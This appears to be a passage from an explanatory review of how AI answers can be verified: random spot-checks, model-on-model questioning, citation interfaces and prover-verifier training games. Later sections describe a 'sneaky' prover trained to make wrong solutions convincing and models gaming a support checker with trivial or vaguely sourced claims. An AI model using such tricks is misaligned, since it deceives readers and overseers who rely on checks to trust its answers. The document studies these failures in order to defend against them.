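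The method works much better when each check can expose an error anywhere. To test whether a large grid of numbers is the correct product of two others, a verifier can add up a random selection of its columns and compare the total with what the true product would give. This takes much less work than computing the whole product. If a single number is wrong, the test catches it whenever the selection includes its column, which happens half the time. A wrong grid passes five such tests at most about 3 percent of the time if the verifier makes no mistakes. In an ordinary answer, checking the other claims usually won't expose a false one, as with the schedule conflict.

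Zhang and colleagues use the grid to show that several small checks can meet an error target that one complete check misses. With the same total effort, multiplying the grids directly has a false-acceptance limit of 6.2 percent, above the 5 percent target, because the person may make a mistake. Five random tests lower the limit to 3.3 percent. But the comparison depends on an invented figure for how demanding the multiplication is. When the researchers halve that figure, the complete check also meets the target.

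Their tests had language models question each other, with no human participants and without the random checks or the acceptance threshold. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Haiku 4.5 challenged it. Answers that Haiku accepted without any revision were right 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for the rest. On a harder exam, Haiku's acceptance was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It accepted 32 percent of the wrong first answers unchanged and 25 percent of the right ones. Plausible replies to every challenge can therefore be a poor reason to accept an answer.

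Existing interfaces meet some of the conditions for the guarantee:

| Condition | How far interfaces meet it |
|---|---|
| The claim stays fixed. | PaperTrail and Attribution Gradients leave the answer alone while the reader opens the evidence. Hippo generates a new answer after edits. |
| The reader has a complete list of what must hold. | Extractors miss some claims, and dividing the answer can't reveal its omissions. |
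| The model can't alter the records. | Original papers and web pages meet this condition, but a model's explanation of them doesn't. |
| Each check has a known chance of exposing an error. | An exact comparison will catch any changed word in a quotation. A model's verdict on whether a passage supports a claim has no such guarantee. |
| The reader's own error rate has a known limit. | User studies report averages, which don't set a limit for a particular reader and check. |
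| The reader decides in advance when to stop. | She stops whenever she likes. |

Comparing a quotation with its source word for word comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it justifies accepting only that the words are in the source. An interface could easily add random selection, with a button that picks five claims and a note on how many errors the answer could still contain if all five pass. This would make spot-checks less misleading, but it wouldn't add claims missing from the list or improve the reader's judgement. If the other conditions aren't met, a reader can still use the claims she has checked without relying on the rest.

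### Models trained to be easy to check

Developers can also try to make the text itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics by rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

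The researchers then trained the model in a game against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns it for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
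3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks work less well.

Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more accurately. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model solved about 60 percent of problems, compared with about 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness.

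Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0 percent of the time, the solver with the translator 56.9 percent, and a model trained in the ordinary game 22.3 percent. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee suggest that the model in their version of the ordinary game may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

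The translation isn't a record of how the solver reached its answer, so it can be easy to check and still unfaithful. It also has to keep the solver's answer, which was wrong for 43 percent of the problems. When the answer is wrong, the translator in the formal version of the game has the same task as a sneaky prover, which is to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and the verifier has to resist. To limit this, Kim and Lee's training reward subtracts points for especially convincing translations of wrong answers.

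More accurate reasoning models don't necessarily write traces that are easier to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer opening sections of a trace and recorded how often they could finish the problem correctly. A trace that skips steps helps a weaker model less. Across 12 open models and about 84,000 traces, usefulness to weaker models fell slightly as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking did well on both, ranking third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

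That test used models as readers, and what helps a small model finish a problem may not help a person find an error. Kimi's traces were also among the longest and most repetitive, which could make them tiring to read. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the traces.

### Rewarding the appearance of support

Training can increase a verifier's approval of answers without making the answers more correct. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. They counted this attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of the game. A verifier ten times larger than that resisted the attacks after the first round, for as long as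 the researchers ran them.

People may fall for the same tricks. As the sneaky prover improved, it made fewer and subtler errors, and people caught them less often. Kirchner and colleagues warn, however, that this part of the study had design flaws. Spot-checks are least useful against such solutions because nearly every step is sound.

A model can take similar shortcuts with linked claims. If developers reward it for the share of its claims that a checker marks as supported, the model can raise that share by adding trivial claims such as "Hubble is a space telescope". It can also write vaguely, leave out an important finding that is hard to source, or cite a passage that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. Passages of that last kind misled some physicians in the CORA study. A reader might trust an answer more because all its claims are marked as supported, even though the training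 made it less informative.

The sneaky role is a partial defence, because it trains the verifier on convincing errors before users see them. But the researchers must know which solutions are wrong. In school mathematics, a program can check this by comparing each answer with the correct one, but there is no answer key for a summary of four papers on Mars. Developers could have experts list the essential findings for a sample of questions, then reward the model for including them as well as for supporting its claims. They would have to keep the lists and some of the expert checks out of training, or the model could learn to satisfy those too.
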